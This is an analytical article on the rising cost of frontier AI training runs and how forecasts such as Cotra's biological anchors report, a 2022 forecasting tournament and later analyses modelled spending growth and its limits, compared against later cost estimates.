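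In April 2024 Amodei, who had left OpenAI and was running its rival Anthropic, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Cottier and colleagues, extrapolating their trend, did not expect a $1 billion run until about the start of 2027. Public estimates so far support the later date. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million. The extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion, so Amodei's figure is possible. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

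These costs cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost of developing a whole model, including experiments, rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, also about threefold a year. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total for the four models they examined. Carey left out salaries, which made the largest projects look cheaper than they were but barely changed how fast their cost appeared to grow.

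### Why the trend broke

The spending limit Carey calculated cannot explain why growth stalled. The largest runs at that point cost around $5 million to $12 million, and he thought a company could pay 1,700 to 4,000 times as much. Even the highest estimate of AlphaGo Zero's cost, $35 million, was less than a five-hundredth of his limit.

Cost did constrain individual projects at much lower levels of spending. Sevilla and colleagues recount that a bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and that OpenAI did not retrain the model because of the cost. That run had cost $12 million or less. A run on the trend would by then have cost $1.4 billion to $3.6 billion, which OpenAI was in no position to pay. Microsoft had given OpenAI $500 million in cloud credits, but those had to cover many experiments. Google could have paid for a run on the trend but chose not to.

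Sevilla and colleagues also mention the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price. The shortage may have slowed the recovery, but it began more than two years after AlphaGo Zero, too late to have caused the stall. Secret training runs could hide some growth, but they are a weak explanation for 2018 to 2020, when the laboratories setting the records still published how they trained their systems.

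The difficulty of parallel training is a better candidate for explaining the slower growth. Epoch AI suggested that until about 2018 researchers were using far less computing power than was available, so they could scale up training quickly by using more existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take time to build. Epoch AI has little confidence in this explanation, but the engineering obstacles were real. A network too large for one chip has to be split into groups of layers that train on different chips and keep exchanging results, and Sevilla and colleagues report that doing this efficiently often takes a dedicated team. AlphaGo Zero had mostly avoided the problem because thousands of machines can play separate games with little communication.

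Later growth fits this account. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the main source of growth since 2018 has probably been more chips in each training cluster. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth, with training time for leading language models rising about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Larger clusters and longer runs took years to build up, whereas the jump to AlphaGo used machines Google already owned.

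The kind of project also changed, which probably explains more of the plateau than any technical limit. The records of 2016 and 2017 came largely from game-playing systems and automated design searches, and after AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go there was little reason to run it again at ten times the size. Language models eventually took over the frontier, but they started far below it. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's first GPT model used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018, and GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much less than two years later. That is a doubling every 1.7 months, twice as fast as the 3.4-month trend, while the overall record hardly moved. Growth in language-model compute slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, once these models had caught up with the largest systems of any kind.

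The change of project was related to what a larger run was expected to earn. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar brought DeepMind publicity but had no customers, whereas OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. In 2021, a reader of Lyzhov's post asked who had yet made enough money from such a model to cover even the first $5 million to $12 million of its cost. Growth in compute was already picking up by then, and compute has since grown about fivefold a year as revenue has arrived.

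A developer with plenty of money may also choose a smaller run if it expects too little return from a larger one. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI also projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. OpenAI had not yet found a productive way to scale up post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training, and competition gave it little time to look for one. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to be larger again.

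## The spending assumption in the 2020 biological anchors report

In mid-2020, when the long plateau in training compute was only just ending, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) set out to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Carey had asked how long one growth rate could last before the money ran out. Cotra needed to estimate how much money would be available in each year up to 2100, so she had to choose a path towards the spending limit as well as the limit itself.

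### How the model reaches a date

For each year, the model compares the compute available with the compute required. The compute available is the most any actor would spend on one run, multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys that year. The compute required is what a transformative system would need with 2020 algorithms, divided by the improvement in algorithms since then. The probability that such a system is affordable in a given year is the chance that the compute available exceeds the compute required.

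Cotra put most of the work into estimating the compute required, which she did in six ways, each tied to a biological quantity. Three of the estimates start from a neural network that does about 10^16 operations a second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. They differ in how long the network must act before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded, and their medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The genome anchor limits the network's parameters to the amount of information in the human genome. The lifetime anchor counts what a brain computes while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP, and the evolution anchor counts what all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave the first three estimates a combined 65% of the weight, the lifetime anchor 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. She assigned the remaining 10%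 to the chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

The report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of it by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and thought a reasonable person could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

The report also makes assumptions about compute prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, which is a tenfold fall every 8.3 years and lies between Carey's two rates. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test halved every 16 months. Because researchers work directly on reducing the compute that test requires, she assumed slower progress for a transformative system, with a halving every two to three years. She used a single path for spending,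 so the spread in her final probabilities comes from uncertainty about the compute required, not about spending.

On Cotra's spending path, the largest training run in 2040 costs about $180 billion. At about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar, it uses 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP. If algorithms have halved the compute requirement every 2.5 years since 2020, that is equivalent to about 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This would be a hundred times the smallest of the three neural network estimates and less than 1/80,000 of the largest.

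### From a few million dollars to $1 billion

The spending path starts with AlphaStar, whose final training run Cotra estimated at about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million. She called it the most expensive run in any published paper, but thought unpublished runs had probably cost more, perhaps $2 million to $8 million. At AlphaStar's price per operation, training GPT-3 would cost about $3 million, which is within that range. She expected the cost of the largest run to rise from there to about $1 billion in 2025.

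Reaching $1 billion requires a 125-fold to 1,000-fold increase in five years, depending on the starting figure, so spending would double every six to nine months. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI risk research, Cotra explained that she had assumed spending would keep rising at its recent pace, "doubling every few months for the next five years".

In a part of his review archived under the heading *Manhattan Project*, Alexander wrote that the result was starting to sound absurd, because OpenAI as a whole had started with $1 billion. Cotra, however, told Filan that the model's starting value of $1 billion was "a little bit low".

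The report's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar implies that its spending figures are amortised, meaning they count only the share of the hardware's price that a training run uses up. At a third of its rated speed, a $400,000 Nvidia DGX-2 would take nearly two years to perform 10^17 FLOP for each dollar of its price. A three-month run would take up about an eighth of that time, so the report's $1 billion run in 2025 would need about $8 billion of hardware.

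### Two years or two and a half

In the model, spending growth slows sharply after 2025. Some accounts give a doubling time of two years, and others give 2.5 years.

The two-year figure is based on how much money companies could raise. The large AI companies of 2020 each had around $100 billion in cash, and Cotra thought their market values would let them borrow several hundred billion more if AI still looked promising. She concluded that somebody could spend low hundreds of billions of dollars on one run by 2040. Spending that grows from $1 billion to $181 billion in 15 years doubles every two years. Alexander rounds the 2040 figure to $100 billion, which would require doubling only every 2.3 years. He compares this spending with the Manhattan Project, which he says took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height. A $181 billion run in 2040 would be almost exactly 0.5% of American GDP if the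 economy grew 3% a year.

According to the forum post *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Cotra first estimated what a company would spend on a whole project and then how much of that would go to the final training run. In the post's account, spending doubles every two years only from 2025 to 2040. Growth then slows until spending reaches the cap of 1% of GDP, after which it grows at the same rate as the economy.

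In the interview, though, Cotra treated 2.5 years as the model's doubling time, and later comparisons of her inputs with other people's forecasts use that number for the whole period after 2025. The two-year and 2.5-year figures can describe the same curve. If spending doubles every two years until 2040 and then takes about seven more years to reach the cap, the doubling time averages 2.5 years over the whole period. This requires growth after 2040 to slow to about one doubling every five years, which is consistent with the gradual levelling-off that the post describes. On this reading, a constant 2.5-year doubling time from 2025 underestimates spending in the 2030s. The largest run in 2035 costs $16 billion at that rate, compared with $32 billion at a two-year doubling time.

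### How a project's budget becomes a limit on one run

Cotra estimated that in 2020 an entire project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became expensive, because developers planning a $10 billion run have a strong reason to economise on everything else.

Cotra based the spending cap on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, from which she estimated that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year on a megaproject for four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because she thought transformative AI would be worth more, both economically and strategically. That makes a total of 5% of one year's GDP. If a project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run can cost up to 1% of GDP. Without the upward adjustment, the limit for the run would be 0.6%.

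The result looks like Carey's limit for the United States government, but the two measure different things. Carey's 1% was one year's spending on a whole experiment, including the runs before the final one, and his starting cost for AlphaGo Zero covered the same items. Cotra's 1% covers only the final run, which is a fifth of the project's total cost, and her starting cost is also for a final run. Each calculation is internally consistent, but Cotra's limit implies a government willing to spend five times as much on the whole project as Carey's limit does.

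The multiple of five is a guess from the report's range of 2 to 10, and the cap is proportional to it. In the table, GDP is $24 trillion in 2025 (in 2020 dollars) and grows 3% a year, while spending doubles every two years from $1 billion.

| Project cost as a multiple of the final run | Cap on the final run, share of GDP | Cap in 2025 | Year the path meets the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | $600 billion | 2045 |
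| 5 (Cotra) | 1% | $240 billion | 2042 |
| 10 | 0.5% | $120 billion | 2040 |
| 100 (the high end in 2020) | 0.05% | $12 billion | 2032 |

Varying the guess within the range Cotra expected shifts the date by five years. But if projects had kept costing 100 times as much as their final training run, even a megaproject could not have paid for a run of much more than $15 billion in the early 2030s.

The cap also has a practical difficulty. A government that spends 1% of GDP a year would have to devote a full year's budget to the final run. To finish in three months, it would need hardware worth nearly 8% of GDP, more than the whole five-year project costs. The cap therefore makes sense only if the run lasts most of a year or the government can borrow machines from elsewhere.

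### Where the path meets the cap

If spending doubles every *D* years from $1 billion and GDP grows 3% a year, the two meet after *t* years, where

2^(*t*/*D*) = 240 × 1.03^*t*

The 240 is the 2025 cap in billions of dollars. For *D* = 2, the solution is 17.3 years, so spending reaches the cap in 2042, when 1% of GDP is about $400 billion. For *D* = 2.5, it is 22.1 years, so spending reaches the cap in 2047, and the run costs about $460 billion. Cotra gave Filan dates for three doubling times while changing the settings in her spreadsheet, and her dates are all later than the calculated ones.

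| Doubling time after 2025 | Year from the formula | Cost of the run that year | Year Cotra gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | $310 billion | around 2035 |
| 2 years | 2042 | $400 billion | |
| 2.5 years | 2047 | $460 billion | 2050 |
| 3 years | 2052 | $540 billion | 2070 |

The formula assumes that spending grows at its full rate until it hits the cap, whereas a curve that flattens as it approaches the cap gets there later. That can explain gaps of two or three years, but hardly the 18-year gap in the last row, for which she may have been reading off the point where the curve had become quite flat. She also described the final level as basically a trillion dollars. If GDP grows 3% a year, 1% of it is only about $500 billion in 2050 and doesn't reach $1 trillion until about 2073.

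This uncertainty about the meeting point has little effect on the near term, because spending stays far below the cap until about 2040 on every path except the one-year doubling.

### The break in 2025

Cotra's spending path has a short burst of fast growth followed by a long stretch of slow growth, as one would expect from Carey's argument. The burst is considerably slower than OpenAI's trend, though early readers took it as a continuation of that trend. If the 3.4-month trend had resumed in 2020 from a $1 million run, with prices falling at Carey's two rates, the largest run of 2025 would have cost between $12 billion and $79 billion. Cotra's figure of $1 billion, combined with her price forecast, implies that compute doubles every five to seven months, close to the rates that later studies found in larger data sets.

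The next table splits the growth in her model among its three sources, in factors of ten per year. It leaves out the eventual slowdown she assumed for prices and algorithms.

| Period | Spending | Cheaper compute | Better algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | 0.42–0.60 | 0.12 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.64–0.87 |
| 2025 until the cap | 0.12–0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.34–0.42 |
| After the cap | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.23–0.28 |

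Rising spending accounts for well over half of the growth up to 2025, about a third from then until the cap, and almost none after that. Garfinkel had expected compute to grow only as fast as prices fell once companies reached their spending limits. The last row is close to that, with algorithmic progress added.

Cotra assumes that spending growth slows in 2025, long before spending reaches either limit. The largest training run that year costs a twentieth of Carey's limit for a company and less than half a percent of Cotra's own cap of 1% of GDP. If spending had kept growing at its 2020–2025 pace, it would have reached that cap between early 2029 and late 2030. The slowdown delays this by 11 to 18 years.

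Cotra derived the two-year doubling time from her spending figures for 2025 and 2040. She had decided that low hundreds of billions of dollars was the most a company would spend on a run by 2040, so any path that rose faster after 2025 would have had to flatten before then. On the two-year path, spending reaches Carey's company limit of $20 billion in 2033 and his government limit of $200 billion in 2040. On his own trend, the largest run would have passed both by January 2024. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because his dates were upper bounds and she assumed that the fast growth would not last.

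### How much the dates depend on the money

Cotra described three tests of the spending assumption in the interview. Raising the starting value from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the chance of affordable transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Shortening the doubling time from 2.5 years to one year increased the chance by 2036 from 20% to 25%. Raising the cap to 10% of GDP mainly changed the probabilities for the middle and later years, because spending doesn't reach even the 1% cap within the next 15 years.

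In both tests, a tenfold increase in spending raises the chance by about four percentage points. The first multiplies spending by 100, or two factors of ten, and adds seven points. In the second, the largest run of 2036 costs about $330 billion instead of $21 billion, or 1.2 factors of ten more, and the chance rises by five points. The effect is small because the estimate of the compute required spans about 22 factors of ten, so one factor of ten covers only a small part of the probability. Filan made the related point that spending cannot rise more than two factors of ten above the cap of 1% of GDP.

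The growth rate is the most important input in Carey's calculation, but it barely changes the probabilities in Cotra's, because she was estimating when compute would reach a threshold that she knew only very roughly.

According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said that she had spent most of her time on the compute required and relatively little on prices, algorithms and willingness to spend. When she announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs "aren't pinned down well". Of the three less-studied inputs, she thought algorithmic progress was the least certain.

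She was also unsure what her spending figures referred to. She told Filan that they assume the people paying believe they have a good chance of getting some extraordinary AI system, without being certain of it. The figures therefore forecast spending in a world where AI keeps looking promising, and they will be too high if investors lose interest. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objected that spending under an obvious incentive to build a transformative system is an upper bound and should not serve as a median. Some people told her that a trillion dollars was too much to believe, and others that it was far less than transformative AI would be worth. She said she would improve the estimate by working out how much of the profit a firm could keep, how much lenders would approve and how much revenue the industry was returning to investors. She expected people to be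 cautious with sums that large.

Spending also affects the probabilities Cotra gave to the smallest compute requirements. She lowered them because, if a transformative system had been cheap in 2020, somebody would probably have built it already. In the interview she said that a system costing $1 million would almost certainly exist, while at $30 billion she was indifferent, and she lowered the probabilities on a sliding scale between the two. At 2020 prices those sums buy 10^23 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The computation in the lifetime anchor would cost about $10 million, near the cheap end, which is part of the reason it received only 5% of the weight. People who expected advanced AI within about five years objected that she was trusting markets too much. Their objection is as much about willingness to spend as about biology, because it implies that in 2020 nobody was looking hard enough to spend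 even a few million dollars well.

### Whether the earlier calculations influenced it

Dario Amodei, the first author of OpenAI's *AI and compute*, was one of the two technical advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to the report, although she stressed that the conclusions were her own. The fast growth she assumed up to 2025 continues the recent rise in spending that Amodei and Hernandez had brought to public attention.

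There is much less evidence that Cotra drew on Carey or Garfinkel. When Filan asked how she had estimated willingness to spend, she talked about recent growth and companies' incentives and credit, without naming either of them. For algorithmic progress she named two sources, OpenAI's 2020 post on image recognition and an older report by Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts. That places Cotra close to the people involved, but it isn't evidence that she used Carey's or Garfinkel's posts. She did say that the central idea of her report, estimating what it would take to search for a program as capable as the brain, "might've been done very briefly in public before". Carey's comparison with the evolution of nervous systems and the 2012 paper by Shulman and Bostrom that he followed would both fit that description.

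The resemblances between the two calculations are considerable:

- Both set the government's limit at 1% of GDP and justify it with the Manhattan and Apollo programmes.
- Both compare training compute with a human upbringing and with the evolution of brains. Carey's lowest figure for evolution is 3 × 10^41 FLOP, and hers is about 10^41.
- Her 0.75% of GDP for past megaprojects is exactly midway between the 1% that Carey gave for the Manhattan Project and the 0.5% he gave for NASA.

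These similarities don't prove that Cotra borrowed from Carey's post. The atomic bomb and the Moon landings are obvious examples of very high government spending on an urgent technical project, and 1% is a round number. The differences suggest separate work. Cotra's brain estimate came from her colleague Joe Carlsmith and is a thousand times lower than the median Carey used. She based company spending on cash and borrowing, while he used research budgets, and her limit was about ten times as high. She also reached the 1% through a five-year project, a step that his post doesn't contain. Clear evidence of borrowing would have to appear in the part of the report that explains the spending forecast.

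Cotra traced the method to older forecasts, associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, that dated human-level AI to when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap. Those forecasts assumed spending of $1,000 or $10,000, which is what a person might pay for a computer. She replaced that sum with the largest amount that a company or government might spend on one training run, and her cap is more than 20 million times higher. Carey had made the same change two years earlier, for a different purpose.

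In 2023, Epoch AI projected when the cost of the largest training runs would pass $233 billion, or about 1% of American GDP in 2021. It credited the choice of threshold to Cotra's report.

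## How forecasters and events tested that assumption

Two years after Cotra's report, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on existential risks and related subjects and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier prediction contests. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. Three of the questions roughly matched inputs to Cotra's model. One asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the other two covered the price of compute and the efficiency of training. Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the answers into Cotra's public spreadsheet to see what dates it would give.

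### What the superforecasters expected

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions. Each forecaster's answers included a low, a middle and a high figure, and Hadshar took the group's median for each. The doubling times are Hadshar's own calculations from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050.

| Spending path | Largest run at the start | Doubling time | Cost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
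| Superforecasters, middle (50th percentile) | $35 million, end of 2024 | 8.4 years | $300 million |
| Superforecasters, high (95th percentile) | $70 million, end of 2024 | 6.7 years | $1 billion |
| Superforecasters, low (5th percentile) | $10 million, end of 2024 | 11.2 years | $50 million |
| Cotra | $1 billion, 2025 | 2.5 years | about $500 billion |

The last column is calculated from the other two, with Cotra's figure limited to her cap of 1% of GDP. Her starting value is 29 times the superforecasters' middle figure, and by 2050 hers is about 1,700 times theirs. Their high forecast doesn't reach her 2025 figure until 2050.

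A single doubling time hides the faster early growth in the superforecasters' middle forecast. According to a reader's comment on Hadshar's later post about the tournament, their middle forecast for 2030 was $100 million and their high one was $250 million. The middle forecast therefore doubles about every four years until 2030 and about every 13 years after that.

The experts' forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's, by about a factor of ten. But only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, and just five or six of them specialised in AI.

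### How the lower path moves the date

Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs for spending, prices and algorithms with the superforecasters' forecasts and left the compute requirements unchanged. The high row below combines the forecasts most favourable to early AI on all three inputs, and the low row combines the least favourable.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
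| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, middle | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, high | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, low | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The middle forecasts delay transformative AI by about 40 years. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending accounted for more of the delay than any other input, but did not report a run that changed spending alone. The forecasts for 2050 are consistent with that finding. The two spending paths differ by 3.2 factors of ten, and the slower fall in prices that the superforecasters expected adds about 0.9. The superforecasters also expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, which offsets some of the combined gap.

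Most of the gap in spending comes from the superforecasters' lower starting value until about 2042, and from their slower growth after that. On their middle path, the largest training run in 2090 would cost about $8 billion, less than half of what Carey thought a company could already afford in 2018.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, defined by a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, would arrive by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35% by then with their inputs, so the 2090 date does not reflect their own view. Their doubts about AI probably lowered their spending forecasts. Cotra had asked what companies would pay if they had reason to expect a transformative system, and few of the superforecasters expected one.

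### The case for each path

Forecasters who predicted low spending mostly started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Several thought the cost of the largest run had stayed at around $10 million for years. One team compared GPT-3's cost with the far higher cost Lyzhov had calculated for a run on OpenAI's trend. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to DeepMind research suggesting there was too little text to train much larger language models. Some expected falling prices and better algorithms to make big budgets unnecessary.

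One team cited AI Impacts and reasoned that the trend would reach $200 billion in 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' total budgets. That figure is Carey's limit for a government, and the team used it to argue that spending would be low. His calculation can't support that conclusion. It rules out a $200 billion run in 2024, but his limit for a company was $20 billion, which is 20 times Cotra's figure for 2025 and almost 600 times the tournament's middle forecast for 2024.

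Forecasters who predicted higher spending looked at company budgets and past government megaprojects, as Cotra had, and expected costs to rise quickly towards those levels. They cited competition between rich companies, rivalry between China and the United States, and the money AI products might earn. A few thought AI could expand the economy so much that no fixed limit on spending would hold.

Cotra based her forecast of $1 billion by 2025 on the recent pace of spending and on what companies such as Google could afford. She thought several companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that showed promising research results, even if it earned little.

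In August 2022, while the tournament was under way, Cotra revised her forecast. Technology companies had suffered in a market downturn, so she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than before. She still moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had a much better estimate of compute prices. Her 2020 estimate had assumed an ageing chip, public rental rates, and chips achieving only a third of their rated speed. Correcting these assumptions raised her estimate of the compute a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. At that price, a $300 million run would use almost three times as much compute as the billion-dollar run in her original forecast.

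In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar judged the superforecasters much too conservative about 2025, while noting that she worked for the institute that had run the tournament. Epoch AI estimated at the time that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train in 2022, which already exceeded the superforecasters' middle forecast for the end of 2024. They had also made that forecast two years after Cotra's, with more evidence available. But Hadshar thought Cotra's main forecast of $1 billion was too high, since Cotra herself had lowered the odds and little time was left. Hadshar chose $650 million, halfway between that and a conservative forecast of $300 million, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

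Hadshar also thought that Cotra's projected spending grew too fast after 2025, partly because wealth would have to be extremely concentrated for one company to spend 1% of GDP on a training run. But she disregarded the superforecasters' long-run rate because their short-run forecasts had failed so badly, and chose a doubling time of three years. Her estimates overall gave a 53% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46%. She expected less spending than Cotra, but cheaper compute and faster algorithms more than made up the difference.

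One reader of that post could not understand why the superforecasters' estimates were so low when Microsoft had already invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Another replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous for mid-2022, before ChatGPT and Microsoft's larger investments.

### What the largest runs actually cost

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, cost roughly $390 million. That is about 11 times the superforecasters' middle forecast, and even the lowest estimate of its cost is nearly twice their high forecast. In July 2025, Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million exceeded their middle forecast for 2050.

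The superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling time is therefore less informative than it looks, because Hadshar calculated it from two forecasts, one of which was far too low. If the superforecasters had known the 2024 cost but kept the same forecast for 2050, they would have been predicting that spending would fall over those 26 years. They were wrong mainly about the level of spending, though they also expected it to grow much too slowly in the years that can be checked.

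Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, the most expensive run of 2025 with a public estimate. Hadshar's forecast of $650 million was about a third too high. A run without a public estimate may have cost more, so these errors are approximate.

Growth up to 2025 also fits Cotra's assumption fairly well. The cost of the largest run rose about 2.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, while her path needed a rise of 2.6- to fourfold a year, depending on its starting point. Her interim forecasts look less accurate. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. No published run came close to either amount by those dates, but she was also counting unpublished runs, so the forecasts could still have been right.

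Her errors in spending and price nearly cancelled out. At the prices she forecast in 2020, a billion dollars would have bought 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Spending was half what she expected, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute as she forecast. Her revised price would have made the forecast worse, because a billion dollars would then have bought nearly eight times Grok 4's compute. Hadshar had judged the revised price more accurate than the superforecasters' price by comparing it with Epoch AI's estimate for chips. A real run probably costs more per operation than that estimate, because chips run below their rated speed and a cluster needs other equipment.

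### The 2026 grading

In February 2026, Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked why Cotra had anticipated the AI boom but put transformative AI around the 2050s, when most people following the field now expected it between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He also graded a successor, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the model simulates software research, hardware research and rising spending on training, and combines them into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.

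Alexander took his data from John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. In Alexander's version, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. He judged that Cotra and Davidson had come "pretty close" on spending and the price of compute but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting about 30% a year instead of 200%. They had also left out the growing length of training runs.

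The evidence on spending favors Cotra's forecast over Davidson's. In Davidson's model, training spending rises about 1.9-fold a year at first, because world output grows 3%, the share of output spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of computing capacity used for training grows 55%. Crox put the actual growth in spending at about 2.5-fold a year, which after five years gives four times as much spending as Davidson's rate would. Davidson also capped training at 10% of the world's computing capacity. His model reaches that cap around 2029, after which spending grows only about 1.2-fold a year.

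Alexander was probably wrong to write that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. He gave the same figure for measured growth in physical compute. Crox put Davidson's forecast for growth in effective compute at 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra's inputs give between 4.4- and 7.4-fold until 2025 and between 2.2- and 2.6-fold afterwards. Crox also calculated a higher actual rate than Alexander did, about 12-fold, because he used fourfold growth in physical compute.

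The omission of run length partly reflects how spending was defined. Alexander counted money for chips and data centres, so using the same chips for longer adds compute without adding spending. Cotra forecast the cost of a run, which rises with its length. Longer runs should therefore already appear in her model as higher spending, and adding them separately would count them twice.

### Where the error came from

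Algorithms account for nearly all of Cotra's error on the largest run of 2025. If they had improved threefold a year since 2020, the same compute would have been worth 243 times as much by 2025. She allowed for a total improvement of three- to sixfold, which would be too low by a factor of about 40 to 80. Her errors in spending and price were factors of 2 and 2.5, in opposite directions.

Growth rates after 2025 lead to a different result. The table shows them in factors of ten per year. The last row uses the growth rate Crox took from Epoch AI's measurements, and the spending column includes the effect of longer training runs.

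| | Spending | Cheaper compute | Better algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after 2025 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Davidson, until about 2029 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Measured growth | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.08 |

Davidson's total falls short by 0.68 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms account for more than half of that, prices for about a quarter and spending for less than a fifth. Algorithms account for half of Cotra's shortfall, spending for nearly two-fifths and prices for the rest. Her figures cover years that had barely begun when Epoch AI took its measurements, so the spending part of her shortfall is an error only if spending keeps growing at the measured pace. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI's latest figure suggests, it becomes the largest part of her shortfall.

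The estimate for algorithms is also the least certain. Cotra relied on a study of image recognition, and Alexander argued that such an easy task had little room left for improvement and that the hardest tasks had much more. But Epoch AI's threefold figure comes from few data points and may include gains from better training data. Critics also argue that it confuses running existing models more cheaply with making new, larger ones better. Crox allowed for this in a conservative scenario where algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, algorithms would account for about an eighth of Cotra's shortfall after 2025, and spending would account for two-thirds.

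Alexander also attributed more of the error in dates to the growth rates than Crox's results support. He wrote that Davidson's model gives 2030 for AGI once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. Crox did move the date from about 2040 to about 2030, but he changed two things. Faster growth in spending, hardware and algorithms brought the date forward only to late 2034. He also cut the compute needed for full automation 5,000-fold, on the assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone brought the date forward to 2032.

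## Later calculations of when spending growth must slow

Cotra and Davidson used spending as one input in estimating when transformative AI would arrive. Other researchers kept to Carey's narrower question of when spending growth must slow, and recalculated the answer as the data changed. Their answers range from 2023 to after 2030. Most of the difference comes from how fast each author assumed compute would grow, but some of the later calculations also cover a laboratory's total spending on compute, not just one training run.

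### The old trend at a constant price

The most alarming calculation came from Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling into the future and assumed at first that the price of compute would not fall. They calculated a price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day from Google's advertised rental price for its TPUs, assuming the chips always ran at full speed. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate but used the lower figure to avoid exaggerating the rise in costs.

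Their trend line called for a run of just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, costing more than $450 million. They then compared the rising cost with some very large sums:

| Benchmark | Sum | When one run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser-fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
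| One year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The United States' GDP | about $26 trillion | June 2026 |

On the same trend line, the cost of a training run would pass Carey's company limit of $20 billion in July 2023 and his government limit of $200 billion in mid-2024. Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend that much. They expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected it already had, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute on their line.

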